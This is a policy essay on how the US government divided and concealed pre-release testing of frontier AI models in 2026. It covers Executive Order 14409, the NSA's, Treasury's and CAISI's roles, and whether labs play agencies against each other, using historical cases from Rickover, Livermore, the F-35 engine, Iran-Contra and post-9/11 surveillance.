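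David Sacks had called the president that morning. Sacks had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until earlier in the year, but by May he only co-chaired a council of outside advisers on science and technology. An official said that he made the call without anyone's knowledge and "derailed" the order. He reportedly told the president that the industry feared voluntary reviews would become a licensing system and slow American labs while China caught up. Bessent's side wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

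Trump had his own doubts about the order. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, and one source said that he simply hates regulation. The phone call may therefore not have outweighed the treasury secretary by itself, and Sacks may have given Trump a reason to do what he already wanted.

Trump signed a similar order 12 days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes from the draft. The draft had let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the lab shared it with other trusted partners. The final order cut this to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. The delay therefore barely changed who would run the tests.

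Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a settled process the government would improvise under pressure. Ten days after the order was signed, Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic. The agencies still had until August to design the process the order called for.

### Who got which job under Executive Order 14409

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the agencies two related tasks. They must develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack, and set the score above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework through which labs can offer the government early access to such models and work with it to choose the trusted partners who get access next. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

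| Office | Part in the tests and the framework | Say in which models count as covered | Other work under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead, on behalf of the defense secretary | Its director decides | Advises Treasury on the clearinghouse |
| Treasury | Joint lead | None specified | Runs a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Joint lead | Advises | Strengthens civilian government networks |
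| National cyber director | Advises, on behalf of the White House chief of staff | Advises | Advises Treasury and CISA |
| President's science adviser | Advises | Advises | None specified |
| Commerce, through NIST | Advises | None specified | None specified |

The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent department can comment on the tests but is not guaranteed a say in which models they cover, which determines whether the framework applies to a lab. The order also omits the director of national intelligence, although the NSA partly answers to that office.

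CSIS saw the chief of staff's role as a sign that political judgment had displaced technical expertise. That may be too strong, because the order has the chief of staff act through the national cyber director, who runs an office devoted to cybersecurity. Treasury's clearinghouse is harder to explain on technical grounds. Frazier and Rozenshtein could not see why Treasury should run it when CISA and NIST were available, and suggested that Bessent's influence might be the reason.

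Administration officials defend the division of work as right for a technology that touches so many industries, according to Gold. The argument has some merit. The NSA can judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network, Treasury knows the banks, and CISA deals with the hospitals and utilities that would have to install the repairs. Because the agencies would do different work, they should be less tempted to wait for one another's results than the duplicate inspectors in Gailmard's model.

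But sharing the work requires the offices to talk to each other, and Gold reports that CAISI had been told to stay out of interagency meetings. The joint leads were also unequal. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and almost all of its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the order left roles in technical work such as benchmarking unclear and relied on existing funds, and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for its clearinghouse. The NSA was probably the only joint lead with enough staff to do much testing.

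The benchmark also covers only hacking. The order assigns no office to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, which was part of CAISI's earlier work.

### CAISI stops publishing

On June 9, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as May 1, as a protest letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) noted.

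The instruction did not stop CAISI's technical work. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington during the June dispute over Anthropic's models, and when he left, CyberScoop wrote that the White House had made the centre a key means of assessing frontier models. Officials evidently valued what CAISI's staff knew but wanted to control who heard it. The reason given for the pause no longer applied once the agencies finished the framework in August, but in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

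Some of CAISI's work did reach the public through the AI testing firm Scale AI. In October Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government had chosen the subject, and the questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. DualChem partly fills the gap left by an order that covers only hacking, but Scale cannot make a lab respond to the results.

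### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final but did not release the document or give a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Officials went through the text with industry staff at private meetings, and companies that weren't invited could not learn what was in it.

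The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

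Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page framework dated July 31 and 28 messages telling labs which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving labs' early customers five weeks before they had finished the rules for doing so. The first message was sent around the time the White House asked OpenAI to release its newest model only to approved partners.

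These messages support part of Allen's complaint, although a lab can in theory decline to take part. They also show that a testing programme can give officials a power few people would expect, which is choosing who gets early access to a model. A bank or power company with early access can repair its systems before attackers get a similar model, so an official who picks the partners is handing out something valuable at the lab's expense.

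The government identified only one record on the legal basis for this, a May 24 draft of the executive order, and withheld it as privileged. A president needs little legal authority to ask companies for help, but more to punish a company that refuses. The public cannot tell whether the framework provides for such punishment.

### The NSA asks for every model

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies or disclose whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

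The ambiguity matters because the NSA wants to use the models as well as test them, as its use of Mythos showed. Such an agency gains from calling a model dangerous, since the label brings it early access to a better hacking tool. It might also hesitate to recommend fixing a weakness that helps its own operations. CAISI had no such use for the models, which is one advantage of a civilian tester, though CAISI's budget does not reflect it.

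The White House told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Sacks had argued in May that the real danger came from Chinese and other models that would gain advanced hacking skills within about six months, and a voluntary programme for closed American models can do little about those.

### The position in December 2026

In the autumn, authority over testing moved closer to the president. On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and includes Emil Michael of the Pentagon and the chairman of the FTC, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI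 Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members. The force therefore includes the official who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, the head of the commission investigating the company, and the treasury secretary whose concerns about Mythos helped reopen talks with it. Trump gave the force the job of coordinating, and each member can still use a department's powers alone. The members would be a collective principal if they instead had to agree before approaching a lab.

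CAISI also got a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives two explanations. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre six months earlier. Each explanation suits the official who gave it, but if the second is right, the White House was already helping to manage CAISI when it ordered the May deletion.

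The Associated Press reported on November 8 that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and money. As of December 2026, the centre is legally part of Commerce but takes much of its direction from the White House, and the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers.

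### Expertise, legal authority or access to the president

Expertise explains part of the outcome. If the main danger is hacking, the NSA is a sensible choice to set the threshold, and even CAISI's supporters might have accepted that. But expertise does not explain why the order gave Treasury a joint lead and left out the government's most experienced testing office, or why CAISI lost two directors in a few months, one of whom the White House removed.

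Legal authority explains less, because no office had a statutory power to test models before release. CAISI had no basis in statute, although a House committee approved a bill in June to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Commerce had the most useful related power, export control, and Axios reported that using it restored Lutnick's standing in the White House. His testing unit gained little. Within days of Commerce's most forceful use of power over a lab, the department was running an export dispute in public while its testers could not publish.

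Access to the president and his closest aides explains more of the record. It best explains Treasury's place in the order, the cancelled signing and probably the cut from 90 days to 30. It explains the NSA's role less well, since that role was already in the draft Sacks opposed and stayed in the order Trump signed. A lab trying to predict who will test its next model should therefore track who has that access, but should also expect the NSA to keep a large role when those people change.

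### What secrecy did to the other principals

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A report that a model can break into a type of system helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. A published test loses its value once labs have trained their models on the questions, which is why Scale kept DualChem's data private. Neither reason obviously applies to a short description of procedures that the participating companies have already seen, unless it includes details of the classified threshold. The government argued in the lawsuit that releasing the withheld material could gravely damage national security.

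As a result, the labs under review may know more about the process than many of the officials and lawmakers who are supposed to check it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown who had access to the framework, which models it covered and whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. A congressional committee without the document cannot tell whether the NSA has set the threshold too high, or whether 30 days is long enough to find a serious flaw. Without access to the NSA's test results, it also cannot rely on them in the way that one of Gailmard's overseers could rely on the other's audit.

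In the June dispute, Commerce said that Anthropic's new models were a security danger, and the company replied that the government's actions had no basis in technical facts. CAISI was the obvious office to publish an independent assessment, but it had received the order to stop publishing only days before. Members of Congress and Anthropic's customers had to decide whom to believe without that assessment.

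## Judging whether the lab is playing one office against another

When officials disagree about a lab, as Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon did for much of 2026, the lab may be able to use the disagreement, or it may just be caught between the offices. The two can look alike from outside because in both cases the lab's executives are talking to several offices at once. An official who guesses wrong may punish a supplier that was trying to obey every office.

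### A strict test

To show that a lab has played one office against another, an investigator must show that the two offices disagreed about what the lab should do, and that the lab knew this and acted on it. The investigator must also show that the lab gained something the offices would have refused if they had first settled the matter between themselves.

Suppose the Pentagon orders a lab to remove a safeguard. The lab complains to a Senate committee, which only sends a stern letter, and the lab complies with the order. It acted on a disagreement but gained nothing. Or suppose the NSA objects on its own initiative and the Pentagon drops the order. The lab gained, but only by luck. The lab would meet the test if its lobbyist had asked the NSA to object, hoping the Pentagon would drop the order, and the Pentagon then dropped it.

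The test does not depend on whether the lab was sincere or broke any law. A lab might believe, correctly, that the safeguard saves lives and still be playing one office against another, because the term describes how the lab got its way. The public sometimes benefits when a lab does this.

The hardest part to prove is usually that the lab gained from the division between offices, because this requires guessing what the offices would have done if they had acted together. The most useful evidence is a dated record showing that one office refused a request, the lab took it to another, and the first office then gave way. Even that record can mislead if the first office had other reasons to change its mind.

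### Five methods and the records they leave

The simplest method is to choose the friendliest office. This works when either of two offices can grant what the lab wants without asking the other. For example, a lab that needs an official test result to reassure its customers might go to whichever agency runs the easier test. Meeting calendars and drafts of the request would show this. Sending a nearly identical request to a second agency a week after the first said no would point to this tactic, while sending it to both on the same morning would suggest only that the lab was thorough.

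A lab can also appeal to an official's superior, if the superior has the power to overrule the official. It helps the lab if the superior knows little about the details and thinks the favour will do no harm. Chief executives who can reach the president have a large advantage. They usually appeal by telephone, so an investigator may need call logs, an official's diary or testimony from somebody who was present. A subordinate's sudden, unexplained reversal of a decision is a good place to start looking.

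Giving different information to different overseers is riskier. A lab might tell the Pentagon that removing a safeguard would take months of retraining, while telling civilian testers that the same safeguard is a light filter it can adjust in a day. The lab can get away with this only while the two offices don't compare what they were told, and secrecy rules often stop them from doing so.

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than thirty years, organised his own office to catch contractors who tried to play one office against another. Contractors, Rickover's representatives at the shipyards and the representatives' assistants all reported to him separately (Duncan 1990, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*). A representative could comment on an assistant's report but not change it. Rickover's field staff and their families were not allowed to socialise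 with contractors. After one audit, he asked how his inspectors knew that the shipyard had not picked its best workers for them to examine. An agency that oversees AI labs could copy much of this fairly cheaply.

A slower method is for the lab to make itself indispensable to one agency. The agency then defends the lab out of self-interest, if replacing the lab would take longer than the dispute is likely to last. The relevant records are internal estimates of replacement time, requests for waivers, and drafts showing who wrote the agency's objections. This method is difficult to tell from good service, because every supplier wants to be hard to replace. A decision that makes sense only as protection, such as a large free offer to one agency in the week that another threatened a ban, would be stronger evidence.

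Finally, a lab can ask the legislature for what the executive refused. Congress controls the money, the Senate confirms senior appointments, and members may have their own reasons to help, such as jobs in their districts. This method leaves the largest public record, including votes, hearing transcripts and lobbying disclosures. The best evidence is a speech or bill clause that the lab's staff drafted.

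### Rickover's two jobs

After the Second World War, Rickover, then a Navy captain, wanted to build a nuclear-powered submarine, but the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, controlled nuclear technology. In August 1948 the Navy set up a nuclear power branch at his urging. According to the defense think tank CSBA, this forced the Commission to create a matching reactor division. Rickover got a post in each agency.

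Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in the official history *Nuclear Navy*, explain how Hyman Rickover benefited from holding posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. Neither agency could easily keep information from him or act without his knowledge. He could speak for the Navy in the Commission's offices and for the Commission in the Navy's, which let him avoid some red tape. He also assembled more people and money than either agency would have provided alone. By 1959 his research budget was $100 million, and the Commission paid 85 percent of it, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association.

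When neither agency would move, Rickover could draft a letter in which the Commission asked the Navy to act, and then draft the Navy's approval. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, other men had to sign both letters, and persuading them often took weeks. Time's *The Man in Tempo 3* made the process sound effortless, with Rickover writing letters to himself and answering them right away. Because his superiors had to be persuaded to sign, they knew what they were approving, and the agencies were often slow rather than opposed. The joint posts put Rickover in an excellent position to play the agencies off against each other, but much of what he did with them was coordination.

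Rickover's fight to stay in the Navy is a clearer case. By 1953 boards of admirals had twice declined to promote him, so he faced compulsory retirement on June 30. The head of the Navy's Bureau of Ships suggested he retire and then return to the same job, but Rickover feared this would weaken his authority. His staff turned to Congress, where they helped prepare material that Representative Sidney Yates read into the Congressional Record and alerted Senator Henry Jackson, who had got to know Rickover while they waited for a nuclear test in the Pacific.

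On February 26 the Senate Armed Services Committee announced that it was holding up the promotions of 39 other captains while it investigated the selection system. The Navy secretary then called a special board to keep several captains on active duty and instructed it to include one with experience in atomic propulsion. The next promotion board had similar instructions. Its engineering officers still refused to choose Rickover, but the line officers outvoted them, and he became a rear admiral.

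This fully meets the test, although Rickover's staff had partly created the disagreement they used. Rickover kept a job the Navy had been about to take from him. Hewlett and Duncan add that the victory brought him hostility and isolation within the service.

Rickover used Congress again in the 1960s, this time to get ships. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's budget for 1967 asked for two oil-burning destroyers and no nuclear frigates. Rickover told the House Armed Services Committee that the frigates should come first and urged Congress to take back powers it had let the executive take over. The committee added two frigates and ordered the Pentagon to build them, but the final law let the president refuse if he told Congress that construction was against the national interest. The Pentagon released the money for one frigate in early 1967 but withheld advance funds for another.

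That April, Rickover had breakfast with the committee's chairman, Mendel Rivers, and agreed to testify again. He testified a week later, and the committee replaced two more conventional ships with nuclear ones. He did nothing underhand, since he had told the Navy secretary beforehand and was answering Congress's questions. The foreword to Duncan's book calls Congress "the real source of his power".

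A lab can't copy all of this. Rickover was an official, and members of Congress could think of him as a public servant with no financial stake. An AI company has more money for lobbying but will find it harder to look disinterested.

### A second weapons laboratory

The founding of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952 more closely resembles the situation of a modern contractor. President Truman had told the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), the Commission's advisory committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, still opposed further research on such weapons in October 1951, apart from a test it recommended. Many people in the Pentagon thought the Commission's work was lagging.

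The physicist Edward Teller wanted a second laboratory to compete with Los Alamos, where scientists had designed the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission was unconvinced, so he took his case to the Defense Department and to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory under contract to the Commission, also argued for it. By late March 1952 Teller had so many allies that the Commission concluded it would have to agree. The new laboratory opened in September as a branch of Lawrence's.

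Teller's campaign used a real disagreement to reverse a refusal, and Lawrence's organisation gained a new site. That probably satisfies the test, although historians have since found that Livermore's creation took several years and involved many more people and institutions than the familiar story of the campaign suggests. The Pentagon might have pressed for a second laboratory without Teller.

An investigator would need more than official summaries. *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, the source notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the bomb's makers, cite a commissioner's diary, the advisory committee's minutes, and a letter from the Joint Committee's chairman to the head of the Commission. Oppenheimer's summary of one meeting left out the discussion of a second laboratory, so someone who relied on official summaries could have missed the argument while it was going on. The omission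 also shows that an adviser who opposes a lab's campaign can control what the principals hear.

The government may have gained from losing this argument. Livermore's first two nuclear tests failed, but in 1956 Teller told a naval conference that within five years the laboratory could design a one-megaton warhead small enough for a submarine's missile, less than a tenth the size of any existing weapon of that kind. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own account acknowledges that he was right. Sybil Francis's MIT thesis *Warhead politics* notes that the two laboratories developed different strategies despite having essentially the same mission. Officials who had resisted the campaign gained a second source of weapon designs and depended less on the first.

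### The engine the Pentagon did not want

The F-35 fighter uses a Pratt & Whitney engine. In fiscal year 1996, Congress told the Pentagon to develop an alternative, which became the F136, built by General Electric and Rolls-Royce. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* reports that the Pentagon budgeted for the second engine until 2006, then tried to end it, saying competition would not save enough to cover the high upfront costs. Congress paid for it anyway in each of the next four years. A 2008 law ordered the defense secretary to spend enough annually to keep both engines in development. By the end of fiscal year 2009, Congress had provided about $2.5 billion.

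Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in February 2010 that the engine would cost another $2.9 billion over five years. He said the Navy and Marine Corps would use only one type in any case, because ships have little room for two sets of parts. The Pentagon and a research institute that works for it found that competition would not save enough to repay the investment, while Congress's auditors found that it would. This kind of disagreement helps any contractor that goes to the legislature, because members can support the contractor without appearing to ignore the evidence.

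Here the disagreement and the gain are obvious, but the companies' part is less clear. The Congressional Research Service records what Congress did, but not who asked for it. Congress had wanted a second engine for a decade before the Pentagon turned against it, so members might have persisted without any prompting. General Electric and Rolls-Royce very likely lobbied them, but to show that the companies played the two sides against each other, an investigator would need their lobbying records and the drafts of the 2008 clause.

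The engine was protected only while it had enough votes in Congress. After the 2010 election, the House voted on February 16, 2011, to remove its funding (Gertler 2011). The Pentagon ordered work to stop on March 24, three weeks before the final spending law passed, and formally ended the programme in April. The companies continued with their own money until December, then gave up.

### Amazon's report and other episodes of 2026

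The details of Amazon's complaint to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about Anthropic's Fable 5 model make it less likely that Amazon was trying to turn the government against a rival. That motive seems plausible at first because Amazon builds its own AI models, and because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models the day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Bessent.

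According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call scheduled for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

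Amazon could have used a disagreement within the government, since Bessent already wanted a more urgent response to such models than the national cyber director did. White House officials chose Bessent's office, though Jassy might seem to have picked it as the most receptive one because, as Axios pointed out, Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing. The government may even have asked for the information. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests for that reason.

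It is also hard to see what Amazon gained. It was not trying to escape an order. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to put in as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it stood to lose money if the government took Anthropic's best products off the market. But Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites a report in which a US official said the administration was unlikely to place similar restrictions on other AI firms, which would have left Amazon's own models with an advantage. On the public evidence, Amazon does not meet the test for playing one office against another. A message showing that Jassy wanted the restrictions, or a government favour to Amazon soon afterwards, would change that judgment.

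The complaint may not have been the main cause of Commerce's order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get its Mythos model. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Officials who already wanted controls then received a worrying report from Amazon, a company they trusted, and may have used it to win an argument inside the government.

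Anthropic's longer list was more like late disclosure than an attempt to tell different overseers different things. There is no public evidence that the company gave one agency a different list from another. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Anthropic comes closer to playing one office against another in its work for the NSA, which kept using Mythos after the Pentagon's ban. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense that the model was so useful that the rest of the government was quietly walking back what the Pentagon had done. The model's usefulness and Bessent's concern about the banks got Anthropic a better hearing than a united government would probably have given it. But Anthropic had good commercial reasons to offer the model to agencies regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon's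 ban survived. An internal plan to use the NSA's demand for Mythos to overturn the ban would show that Anthropic was playing the two against each other, but that evidence is missing.

In May, David Sacks went over Bessent's head and called the president, which delayed the order on testing. Nobody has shown that a lab asked him to make the call. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies offered ideas in August to keep federal contracts flowing, but they may just have been trying to make sales.

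### Punished by one office for serving another

Some people who watched the Anthropic dispute would draw the opposite lesson, that answering to several offices is more of a risk to a lab than an advantage. Bullock and the retired general Jack Shanahan agreed that Anthropic and the Pentagon had been slowly moving towards reconciliation when Commerce acted. Anthropic had built up goodwill at the NSA and the Treasury. It still had only 90 minutes to comply and had received no detailed concerns beforehand, a person close to the company told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

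An office punishes a lab for serving another office only if it objects to something the lab did for that other office. Anthropic's case doesn't quite fit. Defense Secretary Hegseth punished the company for refusing his own department's terms. Commerce acted because of a release to the general public, which no agency had ordered. If the Post's report is right, the NSA both used Mythos and was among those calling for controls. The case does support the view that being useful to one office gives a lab little protection from the others.

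Oppenheimer's case is a closer comparison. He advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which was the kind of advice his committee existed to give. In 1954, under a new chairman, the Commission took away his security clearance, and his opposition to the bomb was among the charges against him. If an adviser or a lab serves today's officials faithfully, later officials may hold that service against them.

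Trying to please several offices can also weaken a project, even if none of them means to punish it. In 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a reactor for an aircraft carrier, partly because Rickover had found allies on the Commission and in Congress. The reactor was also supposed to produce plutonium and electricity, so that it would appeal to several interests. When the Eisenhower administration looked for savings in 1953, none of these purposes seemed urgent enough to save it. Hewlett and Duncan call the mixture of requirements the fundamental error. An AI model that has to satisfy the Pentagon, the banks and the scientific agencies could have the same weakness when the government looks for cuts.

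It is hard to say which outcome is more common. Bans and stop-work orders become public immediately, while evidence of successful manoeuvring tends to stay in diaries and office files for decades. Hewlett and Duncan could describe what Rickover's staff did in 1953 because they saw those files about fifteen or more years later. The public record of 2026 would therefore lean towards punishment even if labs often succeeded in playing agencies against each other. The historical cases lean towards success, since historians remember Rickover and Teller largely because they won.

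### Which outcome to expect

The most important condition is probably whether the offices can grant what the lab wants or forbid it. If either of two offices can grant it, the lab needs support from only one. General Electric and Rolls-Royce could do without the Pentagon's support while Congress was paying. If each office can forbid it, any one of them can block the lab. Hegseth's ban and Commerce's order each took effect regardless of how much other officials liked Anthropic's models.

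Other conditions can shift the balance:

| What to check | Favours playing off | Favours punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The friendly office's power over the hostile one | Strong, as when the Senate held up the Navy's promotions | Weak, as with the NSA, which answers to the defense secretary |
| Speed | The friendly office can act first | The hostile office needs hours and the friendly one needs months |
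| Replacing the lab | Would take years | A rival lab could take over within months |
| What the offices tell each other | Little | They compare the lab's briefings |
| The friendly office's leadership | Stable, like a long-serving committee chairman | About to change through an election or a resignation |
| The hostile official's public position | Easy to reverse quietly | Staked on defeating the lab |

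For an AI lab in December 2026, most of these conditions favour punishment. The executive branch has several powers it can use to forbid a lab's actions quickly, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its systems within about six months. A lab with a model that no rival can match has a better chance of avoiding punishment, but its lead may not last. It can also withdraw from a contract, as the camera maker Itek did from a CIA satellite programme, though export controls would still apply.

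A single national AI project would change this. The government would find it much harder to replace the one lab at its centre, and the lab would depend on money that Congress votes every year. Data centres and suppliers in many states would give members of Congress a reason to defend the lab against a defense secretary who wanted to cancel or redirect its work. Officials who can easily punish an AI lab today could therefore be in McNamara's position a few years into such a project.

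## Judging whether one faction could take over the project

If Congress protected a national AI project and no department could replace the lab at its centre, the officials running the project would also be hard to remove. A few of them might then capture it, running it so that the rest of the state could neither see what they were doing nor stop them. They may not want to seize power. In two well-documented American cases that came close to such a capture, the officials believed that they faced an emergency and that the usual rules were too slow. An investigator should therefore examine how officials run the project before considering their motives.

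### Warning signs

Some signs of capture appear before anyone can prove an abuse. Each of them can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent reason | What makes it alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few people know about the work | It would help an enemy to know | One office picks who may know, and leaves out lawyers and inspectors |
| Secret legal opinions | The opinion describes classified methods | The agency's own lawyers may not read it |
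| Money from outside normal appropriations | An emergency came before the next budget | The money keeps coming after Congress has refused it |
| Exclusive access to the strongest models | Testing before release | No inspector has a model of similar strength |
| AI systems that answer to a person instead of an office | A small team is building a prototype | The system would still obey that person after he left the job |

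Secrecy alone is weak evidence that a faction has captured a programme, because almost every classified programme limits who knows about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that factions have captured 1 in 100 secret programmes. If 90 percent of captured programmes and 60 percent of ordinary ones tell very few people, finding that few people know raises the chance of capture from 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. If half of captured programmes but only 2 percent of ordinary ones hide the legal opinion from the agency's own lawyers, finding that it was hidden raises the chance from 1 percent to about 20 percent. Who may read the legal opinion is probably a better clue than how many people know about the programme.

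The US government showed some of these signs in 2026. The White House withheld its framework for testing AI models and the only record it identified on the framework's legal basis. But more than a hundred organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, several labs were competing, and nobody has produced evidence of a model that obeys one official. This looks more like a secretive policy than a project taken over by one faction.

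### Iran-Contra

In the mid-1980s, White House staff used private intermediaries to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, after Congress had stopped funding their war. In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency involved in intelligence from spending money to support the Contras' fighting. President Reagan had told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras together "body and soul".

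Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, did much of the work. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras $32 million, and private American donors gave more. North worked with Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman. Their network of companies, known as the Enterprise, had its own aircraft, airstrip, ship and Swiss bank accounts. It took in nearly $48 million, according to the congressional committees that investigated the affair in 1987. North testified that the CIA's director, William Casey, wanted an "off-the-shelf" organisation that could run secret operations without money from Congress.

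The Enterprise also handled secret arms sales to Iran, which Reagan hoped would free American hostages in Lebanon. Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected, but in January 1986 Reagan approved the sales and ordered the CIA not to inform Congress. The Enterprise charged Iran far more than it paid for the weapons, and at least $3.8 million of the profit went to the Contras.

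A secret 1985 legal opinion supported North's work. In it, the lawyer for a small presidential oversight board concluded that the ban did not cover the NSC's staff. He had relied on brief conversations in which North and the NSC's own lawyer denied that North was raising money or giving military help. Congress also relied on North's answers. When members of the House Intelligence Committee questioned him in August 1986, he lied, and the committee let the matter drop.

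Events abroad exposed the operation. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured an American crew member, who talked. On November 3, a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales, which a faction losing a power struggle in Tehran had leaked. Justice Department lawyers then found a memo in North's office about the money for the Contras, and the attorney general disclosed the funding on November 25. North had shredded documents, and he and McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, had deleted thousands of e-mails, but the White House computer system had kept backup copies.

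By then the operation had lasted about two years, and Congress had voted to resume military aid to the Contras. Shultz and Weinberger knew enough to oppose the arms sales but never told Congress about them, so disagreement at the top of the government was not enough to expose the operation. The surviving e-mails suggest an easy precaution for an AI project, which is to store records of what officials ask a model to do where those officials cannot delete them.

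### Surveillance after September 2001

The NSA's secret surveillance programme began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the agency could do more. Its director, Michael Hayden, replied that it could not under its existing powers, then described what it could do with further powers. According to a draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General, *NSA IG Report* (2009), Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, wrote the order that President Bush signed on October 4. Hayden was the only person from the NSA who took part, and he said no Justice Department lawyers attended the discussions he was in.

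The order let the NSA collect the content of some international calls and e-mails without the court approval that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required. It also covered metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. In 1999 the Justice Department had told the NSA that the Act did not permit a related plan to trace Americans' contacts through such records, though the department later changed its view. The NSA got its first $25 million for the programme from the director of central intelligence. This funding was much less suspicious than the Enterprise's Swiss accounts, because Congress had not forbidden the spending.

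The White House controlled who could know about the President's Surveillance Program. Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said that the president personally decided every request to inform someone who did not work on the programme's operations. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of five agencies, and its classified annex, *Joint IG Report on the PSP Annex Vol. II* (2009), show how much sooner the people running the programme got access than most of those who might have checked it.

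| Who learned of the programme | When | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General John Ashcroft | The day he approved it | Help from his deputy and his chief of staff, whom the White House would not clear |
| About 90 NSA employees | Within a week | The full text of the order, at least at their first briefing |
| Four leaders of the intelligence committees | October 25, 2001 | Freedom to discuss it with colleagues |
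| The surveillance court's presiding judge | January 2002 | Help from the court's other judges |
| The NSA's inspector general | August 2002 | The 2001 legal opinion |
| The deputy attorney general | Early 2004 | Time, because the order was about to expire |

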